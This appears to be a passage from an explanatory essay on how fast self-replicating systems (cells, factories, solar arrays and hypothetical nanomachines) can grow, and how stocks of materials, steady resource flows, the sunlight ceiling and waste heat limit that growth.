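| Ribosomal proteins only | 6 |
| The same, plus enzymes that make amino acids | 16 |
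| The same, plus RNA and the machinery for making it | 19 |
| A full set of parts, with DNA and a membrane, living on simple nutrients | 41 |
| A full set of parts, living on ready-made building blocks | 16 |

Abner and colleagues found that, for most parts of a cell, the doubling time depends on the number of different kinds and not on the total number, because a cell with twice as many of everything also has twice as many ribosomes to copy them. Membrane proteins, which bring in food and generate energy, are an exception. Fast growth needs so many of them that they fill the whole surface.

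The last two rows of the table show that closure lengthens the doubling time. A cell that makes all its own building blocks takes more than twice as long to double as one that can absorb them from a rich broth. Imported parts can speed up a factory's copying in the same way, as long as the supply keeps up with demand.

These figures are limits for the model and its particular parts, and at least one living cell doubles faster than they allow. *High-cell-density fed-batch cultivations of Vibrio natriegens* gives a doubling time of 9.4 minutes for *V. natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium, in a rich broth, less than half the time *E. coli* needs. According to *Is faster always better?*, this bacterium has at least 13 sets of ribosomal RNA genes, compared with seven in *E. coli*. It also has more genes for the rest of its protein-making machinery.

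In a model that Jun and colleagues describe, a cell grows faster as its ribosomes and the molecules that assist them spend more of their time making copies of themselves, but only up to a point. Beyond that point, the cell has too few enzymes to supply the ribosomes with amino acids, and they sit idle. As with machines and power units, growth is fastest at a particular mix of ribosomes and enzymes.

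The chemist Cyril Hinshelwood proposed a simpler model in 1946, in which each enzyme in a ring makes the next. The ring grows at the geometric mean of the enzymes' separate rates. A ring of two enzymes with rates of 1 and 4 an hour grows at 2 an hour, and doubling either rate speeds up the ring's growth by only 41%. Jun and colleagues reject a later version of this model for real cells, because making a protein faster does not always make a cell grow faster.

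Cells also show how overlapping copies get around a lag. *E. coli* needs at least 40 minutes to copy its DNA, but it can double in about 20 because it starts a new round of copying before the last one finishes. A newborn cell therefore inherits DNA that is already partly copied for its own daughters.

### Why small things copy faster

Freitas and Merkle compared the mass of 126 species and 9 real or proposed artificial replicators with the time each takes to replicate. Across nearly 20 powers of ten in mass, the time rises roughly as the fourth root of the mass, so something 10,000 times heavier takes about ten times as long. On this trend, a one-kilogram replicator needs about seven months and a 100-ton factory about ten years. NASA's lunar factory, with a replication time of one year, was therefore fast for its size. However, the trend is drawn from existing organisms and paper designs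 and is not a physical limit.

Moving parts travel shorter distances in a smaller replicator, which explains much of the pattern. Suppose an engineer halves every dimension of a factory and its parts, and its arms still move at the same speed. Each arm has half as far to go, so it does twice as many operations a second. A copy still has the same number of parts, so the factory copies itself in half the time. Its mass has fallen by a factor of eight, so in this case the copying time is proportional to the cube root of the mass. Freitas and Merkle derive the same rule for factories that assemble small parts into larger and larger ones. They attribute the fourth root in living things to the branching networks, such as blood vessels, that carry supplies around a body.

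Freitas and Merkle recommend building arms close in size to the parts they handle. They expect a large machine that assembles molecules to be very slow, because it may have to move and turn bulky components to place each tiny part.

Industry can use this advantage only up to a point. Some plants have a minimum size, and a power line has to span the distance between the power station and its users. Microbes avoid both limits, but they can't do jobs such as supplying a distant city with electricity.

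### Solar power designed to reproduce

Energy limits how short an industrial doubling time could become, because making almost anything requires it. A power system's energy payback time is the time it takes to produce the energy used to build it, which is about a year for large solar farms today. Most of a panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for decades, but that durability matters little if the number of panels doubles every few weeks.

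A 2026 estimate for a solar power system designed to reproduce quickly puts its payback time at about 10 days. The panels are plastic films less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots unroll and staple to the ground. Each contains two even thinner layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well. In a sunny place, a square metre of panel supplies 40 watts, averaged over day and night. Making that square metre takes 4.1 megajoules, which it produces in about 28 hours.

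The rest of the system takes much more energy to build than the film. Storing power overnight and sending it 1,000 kilometres raises the payback time to 10.4 days. The panels, including extra ones to make up for losses, account for about 1.8 days, the batteries for 2, and the cables, converters and power lines for 6.6. If the users are next to the panels, the payback time falls to 4.3 days. If every process used the least energy that the laws of thermodynamics allow, the payback time for the 1,000-kilometre system would still be 3.4 days.

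The factories that make the system take energy to build too. In an ordinary economy this hardly matters, because a smelter spreads the energy that went into it over decades of production. When growth is fast, the average machine is only 1/λ old, so it has had little time to repay anything. The faster the economy grows, the younger its factories are, and the more of their cost each product has to carry. The payback time therefore depends on the growth rate:

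P = P₀ + λQ

P₀ is the payback time without factories, and Q measures how much energy the factories take. In the estimate, P₀ is 10.4 days and Q is 154 square days. Since λ also has to equal 1/P, the result is a quadratic equation:

λP₀ + λ²Q = 1

Its solution is 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year. The full payback time is then almost 19 days instead of 10.4. The table shows how each addition slows the 1,000-kilometre system.

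| What the estimate counts | Maximum growth rate per year | Shortest doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for the solar system itself | 35 | 7 |
| The same, with delays in production and installation | 29 | 9 |
| Energy for the system and its factories, without delays | 20 | 13 |
| Everything, including the time to build the factories | 16 | 16 |

Longer delays between production steps would slow doubling further. Across four designs, with and without storage and long power lines, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even if transport and waiting add as much as 12 days to each step.

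The estimate's most important assumption is that robot labour is abundant and almost free. The robots that install the system each use one kilowatt for as many hours as a human crew would need, and labour limits the work in no other way. Every component needs to last only one year. Perovskite panels of this kind are not yet in mass production, and laboratories have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. The estimate also assumes decades of engineering progress and enough metals and land.

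The factories exist only as designs. An AI model sized the lightest plausible plant for each step, and most are one to six times lighter for their output than today's plants in the same industries. The transport fleet is 19 times lighter because it runs around the clock. If factories and supply chains were as heavy as today's, the doubling time would be about 32 days, before counting delays. That estimate depends less on the new plant designs, but it still depends on the thin panels and the robots.

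The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they don't generate electricity or send it anywhere. A factory that built things atom by atom would still need batteries and power lines if its users were far away. One that did everything on the spot might double in several days if energy were the only limit.

These figures cover only energy, so they are upper limits on the growth of the whole economy. Mining and smelting probably wouldn't slow growth much. Robots, vehicles and computer chips are harder to judge, because they have longer supply chains and require more precise manufacturing. If chip factories took a year to make enough chips to equip another set of chip factories, the economy could grow at a rate of no more than 1 per year, however quickly the solar panels multiplied.

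## When a finite stock runs out

Replicators that depend on a finite stock, such as the food in a flask or the copper in the ground, can double only so many times:

number of doublings = log₂(limit/start)

Here "start" is the number of replicators at the beginning, "limit" is the largest number the stock can supply, and log₂ gives the number of doublings from one to the other. If there is enough material for 1,024 factories, including the first, the population can double ten times.

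Ten times as much material allows only 3.3 more doublings, because log₂(10) is about 3.3. If the number of factories doubles every year, that postpones the end of growth by about three years and four months. The last doubling uses half the stock. Six doublings before the end, the factories have used less than 2% of it, so a shortage can seem remote until shortly before it arrives.

### The bacterium that would outweigh the Earth

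A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms and the Earth about 6 × 10²⁴. The Earth is about 6 × 10³⁹ times heavier, a ratio that takes about 132 doublings to reach. If a cell and its descendants doubled every 20 minutes and never ran out of food, they would weigh a gram after 13 hours and as much as the Earth after 44 hours.

The engineer Eric Drexler made a similar calculation in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. A microscopic machine floats in a bottle of chemicals and copies itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours there are more than 68 billion machines, and in less than a day they weigh a ton. At that rate they would outweigh the Earth before the end of the second day. But the chemicals would run out within the first day, and dismantling a planet would also take enormous amounts of energy.

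### Years of supply

People often describe a stock by how long it would last at today's rate of use. Lithium is an example. Its reserves, the known deposits that companies can profitably mine today, are about 30 million tonnes. Mines extract about 240,000 tonnes a year, so the reserves would last 125 years. If use grows at a rate r, they last for only

T = ln(1 + rS/C)/r

years, where S is the stock, C is the amount used per year at the start, and ln is the natural logarithm.

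| Growth in lithium use | Years until 30 million tonnes run out | Years until 300 million tonnes run out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 1,250 |
| 3% a year | 52 | 122 |
| Doubling every year | 6.5 | 9.8 |

The larger stock lasts more than a thousand years longer if use is constant, but only about three years longer if use doubles every year. An error in estimating a stock therefore matters much less when growth is fast.

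### A culture in a closed flask

*Survival guide* (Pletnev, Osterman and colleagues, 2015) describes what happens to *E. coli* in a flask when nobody adds more food. At first the cells hardly divide while they adjust to the new broth. After this lag phase they grow exponentially, and a standard laboratory strain doubles about every 30 minutes. When the food runs out, the culture enters a stationary phase, in which about as many cells divide as die. Waste builds up, and eventually most of the population dies. The survivors live on nutrients from the dead cells and can last for weeks or months.

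In controlled modern microbial cultures, exponential growth leads straight to starvation and decline, according to Panikov (2021) in *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*. Textbooks draw the growth curve with a plateau before the decline, which Panikov considers a mistake. He traces it to a 1918 paper by the bacteriologist Robert Buchanan, who drew the curve without any data points. Other researchers' published measurements from that time rose to a sharp peak and then fell.

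Other experiments support only part of this. In *Spatiotemporal development of expanding bacterial colonies driven by emergent mechanical constraints*, *E. coli* stopped growing abruptly when their glucose ran out. The number of living cells then halved about every three and a half days with air and every eight hours without it. But in *Distinct Survival, Growth Lag, and rRNA Degradation Kinetics during Long-Term Starvation*, the number of living cells stayed roughly constant for five days. Cultures without carbon then declined steadily, while those without phosphorus suddenly lost more than 90% of their living cells and then declined slowly or not at all.

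The number of cells counted as alive also depends on the method researchers use. *MazEF-rifampicin interaction suggests a mechanism for rifampicin induced inhibition of persisters* reports that by 72 hours, 95% of the *E. coli* could no longer form colonies, yet almost all of them still looked alive under a stain that distinguishes living cells from dead ones. Either way, a plateau in a closed flask is temporary, because cells need energy to stay alive and the flask has no new supply.

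Fast growth can make the decline steeper. In *Slower growth of Escherichia coli leads to longer survival in carbon starvation* (2020), Biselli, Schink and Gerland grew *E. coli* on different foods, then moved the cells to a medium with no carbon. Cells from a rich broth died more than five times as fast as cells that had grown slowly on mannose, a sugar. The slow-growing cells needed less energy to stay alive.

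### Overshoot and collapse

Bacteria with a stock of sugar lack the gradual brake that makes a logistic curve level off smoothly. In the biologist Jacques Monod's equation, which Panikov compares with the logistic one, growth depends on how much food is left:

growth rate = r × S/(S + h)

S is now the concentration of food, r is the growth rate when food is plentiful, and h is the concentration at which cells grow at half that rate. In the table, h is set to one thousandth of the starting concentration.

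| Share of the ceiling reached, or of the food eaten | Logistic growth rate, as a share of r | Monod growth rate, as a share of r |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 50% |

Cells that double every 20 minutes would eat the last 10% of the food in a flask in about three minutes. Growth then stops, but deaths continue, so the population shrinks. The population has overshot, meaning it grew larger than the flask could support for long. The logistic equation, with its permanent ceiling, better describes a culture fed at a steady rate.

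Nutrients stored inside cells can prolong the overshoot. Panikov notes that bacteria go on dividing after they have taken up all the phosphate in a flask. Each division splits the phosphorus already in the cell, so each new cell has less of it. Real cells also change their composition as food runs low, so Monod's equation is only an approximation.

Self-replicating factories might collapse or just stop growing when a resource runs out, depending on how they use it. They stop working when their fuel runs out, but if they run out of copper for new machines, they can keep the old ones running and reuse the copper from those that wear out.

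### Ore gets poorer

Most mineral stocks don't run out at a definite moment. They become more expensive, because miners tend to take the richest and most accessible ore first. An ore's grade is the share of it that is metal, and if miners recover all of the metal,

tonnes of ore per tonne of metal = 1/grade

The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, so a tonne of copper now takes 200 tonnes of ore instead of 50. The energy and equipment needed for digging and crushing rise roughly in proportion to the amount of ore. Smelting needs about the same energy and equipment per tonne of copper as before, because mines first separate the copper mineral from most of the waste rock and send smelters much the same concentrate whatever the grade of the ore.

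### Skinner's mineralogical barrier

The geologist Brian Skinner argued that for scarce metals this gradual increase would end in a jump. Skinner (1979) explains in *Earth resources* that common rocks consist mostly of silicates, minerals built from silicon and oxygen. A scarce metal rarely forms its own mineral in such rock. Its atoms replace similar atoms in the silicate crystals, as lead replaces potassium in mica. Most metals form separate minerals only where an unusual process has concentrated them to about 0.1% or more. Miners can crush rock and collect the grains of a separate mineral, but to extract atoms from a silicate they would have to break down the crystals chemically.

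The table converts Skinner's estimates for copper into megajoules. Copper sulfide is the mineral in most of today's copper ore.

| Copper content | Energy per kg of copper from sulfide ore (MJ) | Energy per kg of copper from silicate rock (MJ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 120 | 850 |
| 0.1% | 580 | 5,700 |
| 0.01% | 5,400 | 56,000 |

Extracting copper from silicate rock takes about ten times as much energy as extracting it from sulfide ore when both contain 0.1% copper. That is about the lower limit for sulfide ores, and common rock contains even less. Switching from 0.1% sulfide ore to rock with 0.01% copper would multiply the energy needed by almost 100. *Long-term adequacy of metal resources* (1977), from the US Geological Survey, likewise warns that recovering metals from silicates could take orders of magnitude more energy.

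The silicate figures are rough because Skinner had no real process to measure. He took the energy needed to extract aluminium from clay and multiplied it by about 50, since the copper-bearing mineral would contain much less metal. He considered the result optimistic.

By his estimate, ore minerals contain only 0.001 to 0.01% of the crust's supply of a scarce metal. The rest would in principle allow another 13 to 17 doublings, though most of it is too deep to mine. He expected every metal that makes up less than 0.01% of the crust to reach the barrier, including copper, lead, tin and silver. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier because they are abundant enough to form their own minerals in many common rocks.

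The barrier depends on there being little copper in grades between rich ore and ordinary rock, which is still a hypothesis. Skinner pointed to a possible intermediate source: lumps of manganese and iron oxides on the deep-sea floor, called nodules, some of which contain as much as 1.5% copper. Nodules in one region of the Pacific hold an estimated 230 million tonnes of copper, about ten years of current production.

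### How far today's deposits would go

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, has studied how fast an automated economy could grow. According to Forethought, a research group that interviewed him, he argues that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier to such growth. Estimates from 2026 show how depletion would affect an economy that used materials as today's does.

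People have mined about 800 million tonnes of copper so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. An economy twice as large would therefore need roughly another 800 million tonnes.

| Size of the economy compared with today | Total copper mined (million tonnes) | Ore grade | Mining equipment per tonne of copper compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 0.37% | 1.4 |
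| 5 | 4,000 | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 0.15% | 3.3 |

The last row is doubtful because an economy ten times as large would need over 7 billion more tonnes of copper, and geologists estimate that only 5 to 6 billion tonnes remain, including undiscovered deposits. Its copper mines would also be close to Skinner's barrier. Iron is much easier, because even a tenfold economy would need at most 1.4 times as much mining equipment per tonne.

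These increases hardly slow growth. If mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc took two to three times as much equipment as today, and mining iron took 1.5 times as much, the maximum growth rate of a fully automated economy would fall by only 2 or 3%, from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Mining accounts for about 4% of the work that goes into new equipment and buildings, so doubling the work of mining raises the total by about 4%. This reasoning no longer holds beyond the barrier. If copper mining were 1% of the total work and came to need 100 times as much, the total would roughly double.

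Oil is a tighter limit than copper, because people burn most of the oil they use. The world has extracted nearly 1.6 trillion barrels and could recover about 1.5 trillion more. Building today's factories, roads, houses and machines took roughly 500 billion barrels. Just two more doublings would quadruple the economy and require three more sets of these, which would take all the remaining oil even if nobody burned any for other purposes. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last for many more doublings, but burning it would be disastrous for the climate.

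A commenter on these estimates objected that companies can already make oil from coal and gas. This would extend the oil supply, but it would require many new plants and worsen climate change. The economy could also switch to electricity, but relying on solar panels like today's would cut its maximum growth rate by more than half. Having to give up oil would therefore slow growth much more than poorer ores would, unless power systems became much cheaper to build.

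### Materials for a very large solar build-out

The thin-film solar system described earlier, which could double in weeks, would need some unusual elements. The table gives the amounts for the design with storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines. The world now uses about 18 terawatts (TW) of power, and generating 6,000 TW would take panels on all the Earth's land.

| Element | Needed for 18 TW (million tonnes) | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | Needed for 6,000 TW | Reserves today |
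|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 |

At 100 TW, two and a half doublings from current power use, solar panels would need more caesium and iodine than today's reserves contain. Seawater contains vast amounts of iodine, but extracting it costs more. Caesium is harder to find, but only the light-absorbing layer uses it, and a design without it should be possible. By the time power reaches 1,000 TW, the panels would also need more tin and nickel than reserves contain. Demand for copper would exceed reserves only later, when panels cover a large part of the land.

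Reserves can grow as prices rise and prospectors find new deposits, so these are not fixed limits. Known nickel deposits, including those not worth mining today, contain at least 350 million tonnes, which is more than enough for 1,000 TW.

### Substitution and recycling

Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, and motors with aluminium windings are only about 1.3 times as large and heavy as those with copper. Many batteries now contain no cobalt. But some substitutes are much worse. The strongest magnets use the rare-earth element neodymium, and ferrite magnets made without it store about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size.

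Past warnings about shortages have often underestimated such changes. Roots of Progress, a group that studies technological progress, points out that Malthus wrote just as humanity was about to escape the limits of farmland. Skinner replied to this kind of optimism that people had never had to use technology to deal with a real global shortage of any material. *Second iron age ahead*, also by Skinner, accepts that people replace a metal when its supply fails, but argues that limits on metals matter more than energy shortages because nobody can use much energy without metal machines.

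Another commenter raised the harder case of gold and silver. By a quick estimate, matching the output of today's mines by extracting both metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Gold makes up a few billionths of the crust, so producing one tonne would require hundreds of millions of tonnes of rock. The commenter accepted that people would use less as prices rose, but pointed out that gold is important in electronics. Most gold goes into jewellery and bars, so electronics makers could draw on a large existing stock. That would help for several doublings, after which they would need another material.

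Recycling can supply only a small share of the metal a fast-growing economy needs, because today's scrap comes from products made when the economy was much smaller. If products last L years and production grows at rate λ, scrap can supply at most a share exp(−λL) of the metal in new products. This limit is about 40% for products that last 30 years in an economy growing at 3% a year, and about 0.1% for products that last ten years in an economy that doubles every year.

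Recycling matters more once growth stops. The thin-film solar system has parts that need to last only a year, so a completed system would have to recover nearly all of its materials every year. If it lost 10% each time and had no new supply, half the original stock would be gone in less than seven years.

In the near term, equipment and processing are more likely to run short than ore. In *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) expect AI data centres to increase demand for critical minerals mainly through power infrastructure and electrical equipment, and less through chips. They list mineral processing capacity among the main constraints. A country with plenty of ore can still wait years for enough refineries and transformer factories.

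## When a resource arrives at a fixed rate

If a village spring gives 10,000 litres of water a day and each person uses 50, the spring can supply 200 people. For any flow limit,

largest population = supply per day / need per head per day

A population that doubles steadily reaches this ceiling after log₂(ceiling/start) doublings, the same formula as for a stock. It can then stay at the ceiling because its supply continues, whereas bacteria that have eaten all the sugar in a closed flask starve.

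### The chemostat

Biologists hold bacteria at such a ceiling in a chemostat, which Monod and, independently, Aaron Novick and Leo Szilard described in 1950. A pump adds fresh broth to a stirred vessel at a constant rate, and the same volume of used broth flows out, carrying cells with it. In this example, sugar is scarce and the cells have plenty of every other nutrient.

The cells' growth rate, g, follows Monod's law, r × S/(S + h), where S is the concentration of sugar in the vessel and r and h mean the same as before. Two equations then keep track of the cells and the sugar:

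cells: dN/dt = gN − DN

sugar: dS/dt = D(F − S) − gN/Y

N is now the mass of cells per litre. D is the dilution rate, the fraction of the vessel's volume that the pump replaces per hour. F is the concentration of sugar in the fresh broth, and Y is the mass of cells that can grow from one gram of sugar. The first equation describes how cells multiply and wash out. The second describes how sugar flows in and out and how the cells eat some of it.

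In a steady state, neither amount changes. The first equation then requires g to equal D, so the cells multiply exactly as fast as they wash out. Solving both equations gives

S = hD/(r − D)

N = Y(F − S)

Suppose a one-litre vessel receives half a litre of broth an hour, so D is 0.5 per hour. Let r be 1 per hour, h 0.01 grams per litre, F 10 grams per litre and Y 0.5. The sugar settles at 0.01 grams and the cells at almost 5 grams. Dividing supply by need gives about the same mass of cells, since the pump delivers 5 grams of sugar an hour and each gram of cells eats one gram an hour.

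The cells still double every 83 minutes, but the outflow removes them just as fast. If an accident kills half of them, sugar builds up, the survivors grow faster, and the population returns to 5 grams.

Doubling the sugar in the fresh broth doubles the population. Pumping the broth faster also delivers more sugar, but it doesn't double the population, as the table shows. The cells have to grow faster to keep up with the outflow, so each cell needs more sugar.

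| Dilution rate (per hour) | Sugar left in the vessel (g/litre) | Cells (g/litre) | Doubling time of the cells (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 5.0 | 416 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 83 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 5.0 | 46 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.5 | 42 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0 | Too slow to keep up |

### Plateau or straight line

A fixed supply makes the number of replicators level off if they need it to keep running, but grow linearly if they need it only once, when they are new. Suppose each new excavator needs one special bearing, and suppliers deliver 1,000 bearings a year. If excavators never wear out, the fleet grows by 1,000 a year as long as deliveries continue. Its annual growth rate falls from 100% in the second year to 10% in the eleventh and 1% in the hundred and first. The lunar factory with fixed imports also grew linearly.

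Wear eventually turns the straight line into a plateau. If an excavator and its bearing last 20 years, then after 20 years 1,000 old machines retire for every 1,000 new ones, and the fleet stays at 20,000:

plateau = new machines per year × average lifetime

The chemostat follows this rule too. Its sugar supports 2.5 grams of new cells an hour, and a cell stays in the vessel for two hours on average, so the vessel holds 5 grams of cells.

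Self-replicating machines need energy both to build copies of themselves and to run. If that energy arrives at a fixed rate, a growing fleet uses more and more of it to run, until only enough is left to replace machines that wear out, and the fleet's size levels off.

### The sunlight ceiling

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts humanity's energy use at 633 billion billion joules a year, or about 20 terawatts (TW). Other estimates range from 18 to 23 TW, depending partly on what they count. About 174,000 TW of sunlight reaches the Earth, which reflects 30% of it and absorbs the remaining 120,000 TW or so. That is about 6,000 times human energy use, which would have to double 12.6 times to match it.

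If energy use doubles every 30 years, close to its average pace over the past century, it will match the sunlight Earth absorbs in about 380 years. If it doubles every year, as it might in a fast automated economy, it will match it in less than 13 years. After six years, it would still be about 1% of absorbed sunlight.

The usable ceiling is lower, since covering all the Earth's land with the thin solar panels described earlier would supply about 6,000 TW. That is 8.2 doublings from today's use, which would take about 250 years at the slower pace and eight years at the faster one. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* gives an efficiency of about 20% for current solar cells and an absolute limit of about 70%, so better panels could add at most about 1.8 doublings.

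A given supply could also run more machines if they were more efficient. But Murphy (2022) points out in *Limits to economic growth* that electric motors already turn 80 to 90% of their electricity into motion, and that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. He expects most uses of energy to improve by much less than a factor of ten, so efficiency would add fewer than 3.3 doublings.

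### A solar farm that builds itself

In 1995 the physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a replicator that would spread across deserts and collect sunlight. In *Robot, Build Thyself*, Bass describes a colony of small robots called auxons, which uses soil, air and sunlight as inputs. Each auxon has a single job. Some scrape up an inch of soil, and others carry it to electric ovens, which separate it into metals and silicon. Other robots shape these materials into machine parts and solar panels, and assemble them.

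Ordinary soil is a poor ore, with perhaps 5% iron compared with 30% in a good mine. Lackner and Wendt accepted this because a colony with abundant energy could process more soil. They planned to strip the oxygen from metals with silicon and carbon at very high temperatures, then recycle the silicon and carbon, to avoid needing rare ingredients such as the fluorides that aluminium smelters use.

According to Freitas and Merkle, the colony would double every three to six months. A built-in constraint would stop its growth at a size its designers had chosen, and its whole output could then go to other uses, such as desalinating seawater or removing carbon dioxide from the air. According to Bass, a colony of one million square kilometres, about 4% of North America, would produce 25 times the world's electricity output in the mid-1990s, and one of ten million square kilometres would provide the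 basis for a sustainable world economy.

Bass also writes that a colony the size of a football field could cover the continent in ten years. That would take about 32 doublings, which is 16 years if each takes six months and eight years if each takes three, so the claim requires a doubling time near the short end of the range. The million-square-kilometre colony would take 27 or 28 doublings. About seven more would cover all the land on Earth, so the built-in constraint is important. Lackner suggested a further control, a radio signal that would shut down the solar panels.

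The doubling time is a design goal, and the proposal doesn't show that such a colony could reach it. Freitas and Merkle note that Lackner and Wendt showed only that the ten most common elements in soil could supply the chemicals for their process, and did not work out what the robots, furnaces and chip plant would be made of. Lackner and Wendt admitted that hydrogen could easily leak from equipment at 1,800°C. Freitas and Merkle add that the escaping hydrogen might explode on contact with air.

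### Waste heat

Fusion is a possible source of energy besides sunlight. Reactors could use deuterium, a form of hydrogen found in the oceans, as fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium could supply today's energy use for 25 billion years, or for about 680 years if use grew by 3% a year. But nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The Earth has to become warmer to radiate more, so the limit on the rate of energy use depends on how much warming people will tolerate.

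Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive a formula for the warming. For an average surface temperature of 288 kelvins (15°C), it is

warming in °C = 288 × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

where q is the extra heat as a fraction of absorbed sunlight. The fourth root appears because a body's radiation rises as the fourth power of its temperature. The table applies the formula to energy from sources such as fusion, fission and fossil fuels, which release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked away.

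| Non-solar energy use (TW) | Compared with all energy use today | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks (°C) | Years to reach it if use doubles every 30 years | Years if use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,200 | 60 | 1% | 0.7 | 177 | 5.9 |
| 12,000 | 600 | 10% | 7 | 277 | 9.2 |
| 120,000 | 6,000 | 100% | 54 | 377 | 12.6 |

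Waste heat is a minor problem today. Averaged over the Earth's surface, it comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. If energy use grew to 60 times today's level, waste heat would add nearly as much heat as those gases do now.

The formula leaves out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If the climate responded to waste heat as strongly as it does to greenhouse gases, 1,200 TW would eventually warm the surface by about 2°C instead of 0.7°C. Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe. The formula gave a warming of 0.36°C, and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C.

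They also cite a modelling study that found a rapid rise of about 6°C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. By the formula, non-solar energy use would cause that much warming about three and a half doublings before it matched absorbed sunlight.

### Why solar power counts differently

Most of the sunlight that falls on a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The panel adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers.

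Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on desert sand, which absorbs 65 of them. A solar panel in the same place absorbs 90 watts and turns 20 of them into electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it. The panel therefore adds 25 watts of heat to the Earth to supply 20 watts of electricity. A typical nuclear power station releases about 60 watts of heat to supply the same 20 watts, including the heat from using the electricity. If the panel covers dark ground that already absorbs 85 watts, it adds only 5 watts of heat.

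Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels would add heat equal to 30% of the power they supplied. Real panels over bright sand add more heat per unit of power because they turn so little of the light into electricity. With the desert figures above, ten million square kilometres of auxons would supply about 350 TW and warm the Earth by roughly 0.3°C before feedbacks.

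Solar power from space lacks this advantage. If satellites collect sunlight that would have missed the Earth and beam the energy down, all of that energy adds heat to the planet.

### Microscopic replicators and their heat

Heat could also slow replicators that have plenty of material and fuel. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, analysed hypothetical microscopic machines that turn living matter into copies of themselves. Nobody has built anything like them. If heat were no constraint and one such machine and its descendants copied themselves every 100 seconds, they would consume the biosphere in about two hours.

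Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat. He then asked how fast the machines could work without raising the Earth's average temperature above a chosen level. If that level is 27°C, they reach the heat limit when their mass is only 0.001% of the mass of living things. From then on their total heat output cannot rise, so they can add only a fixed mass of new machines per second. Growth is then linear, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

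The first 95 or so doublings take less than two hours, and the last 17 take about seven months. If the machines could warm the planet by only about 4°C, the whole process would take about 20 months.

The limit depends more on how fast the process releases heat than on the total amount. Freitas estimates that burning the entire biosphere would warm the oceans and land by only about 0.01°C if the heat spread evenly through them. In his scenario, the heat can't spread that far in time because the machines sit in a thin layer on the surface, surrounded by air, which conducts heat poorly.

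The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. If the machines released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which may be possible in theory, the heat-limited phase would be 1,000 times shorter. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Machines that tolerated more heat could also finish sooner. He chose the boiling point of water as one possible upper temperature limit, because above it the living matter the machines feed on would boil.

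### Murphy's argument about economic growth

In *Nature Physics*, the physicist Murphy applied the heat limit to the ordinary economy. Energy use has grown by 2 to 3% a year for about a century. At 2.3% it grows tenfold every century, so the 18 TW that Murphy gives for today's use would become about 1,000 TW by 2200. The Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. Murphy uses this to illustrate why the trend cannot continue, and expects energy use to stop growing much sooner.

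Murphy's main conclusion is about the economy, which he expects to stop growing well within a century of the end of physical growth. Once supplies of energy and materials stop growing, the economy can grow only through activities that need little of either, such as counselling or trading art. Suppose physical goods then make up half of the economy. If the economy keeps growing by 2.3% a year, their share falls to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then cost people almost nothing, even though everyone needs them and the supply is fixed. Murphy considers this absurd, since one person could buy up the entire supply and raise the price.

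In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Abbot and Malani (2025) reply that the date is far less certain. They replace boiling with a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the planet can no longer shed heat fast enough to stop warming. At 2.3% growth, this would happen in about 300 years. But economic output per unit of energy rose by 1.2% a year between 1965 and 2020. If that continued and the population stayed constant, income per person could grow by 1.2% a year without using more energy.

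In a model of how innovation might change this trend, the result depends mostly on how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. The heat limit arrives in less than 100 years with the median estimate from earlier research on various industries, but it never arrives if the value is slightly more optimistic than the one that matches recent history.

Growth of 1.2% a year for 1,000 years would multiply the output from each unit of energy by about 150,000. The value of services could conceivably rise that much because it depends on what people will pay. Most physical processes cannot become that much more efficient because they need a minimum amount of energy, as smelting a tonne of aluminium does. Replicators consist of physical parts, so an energy ceiling limits them much more directly than it limits an economy's income.

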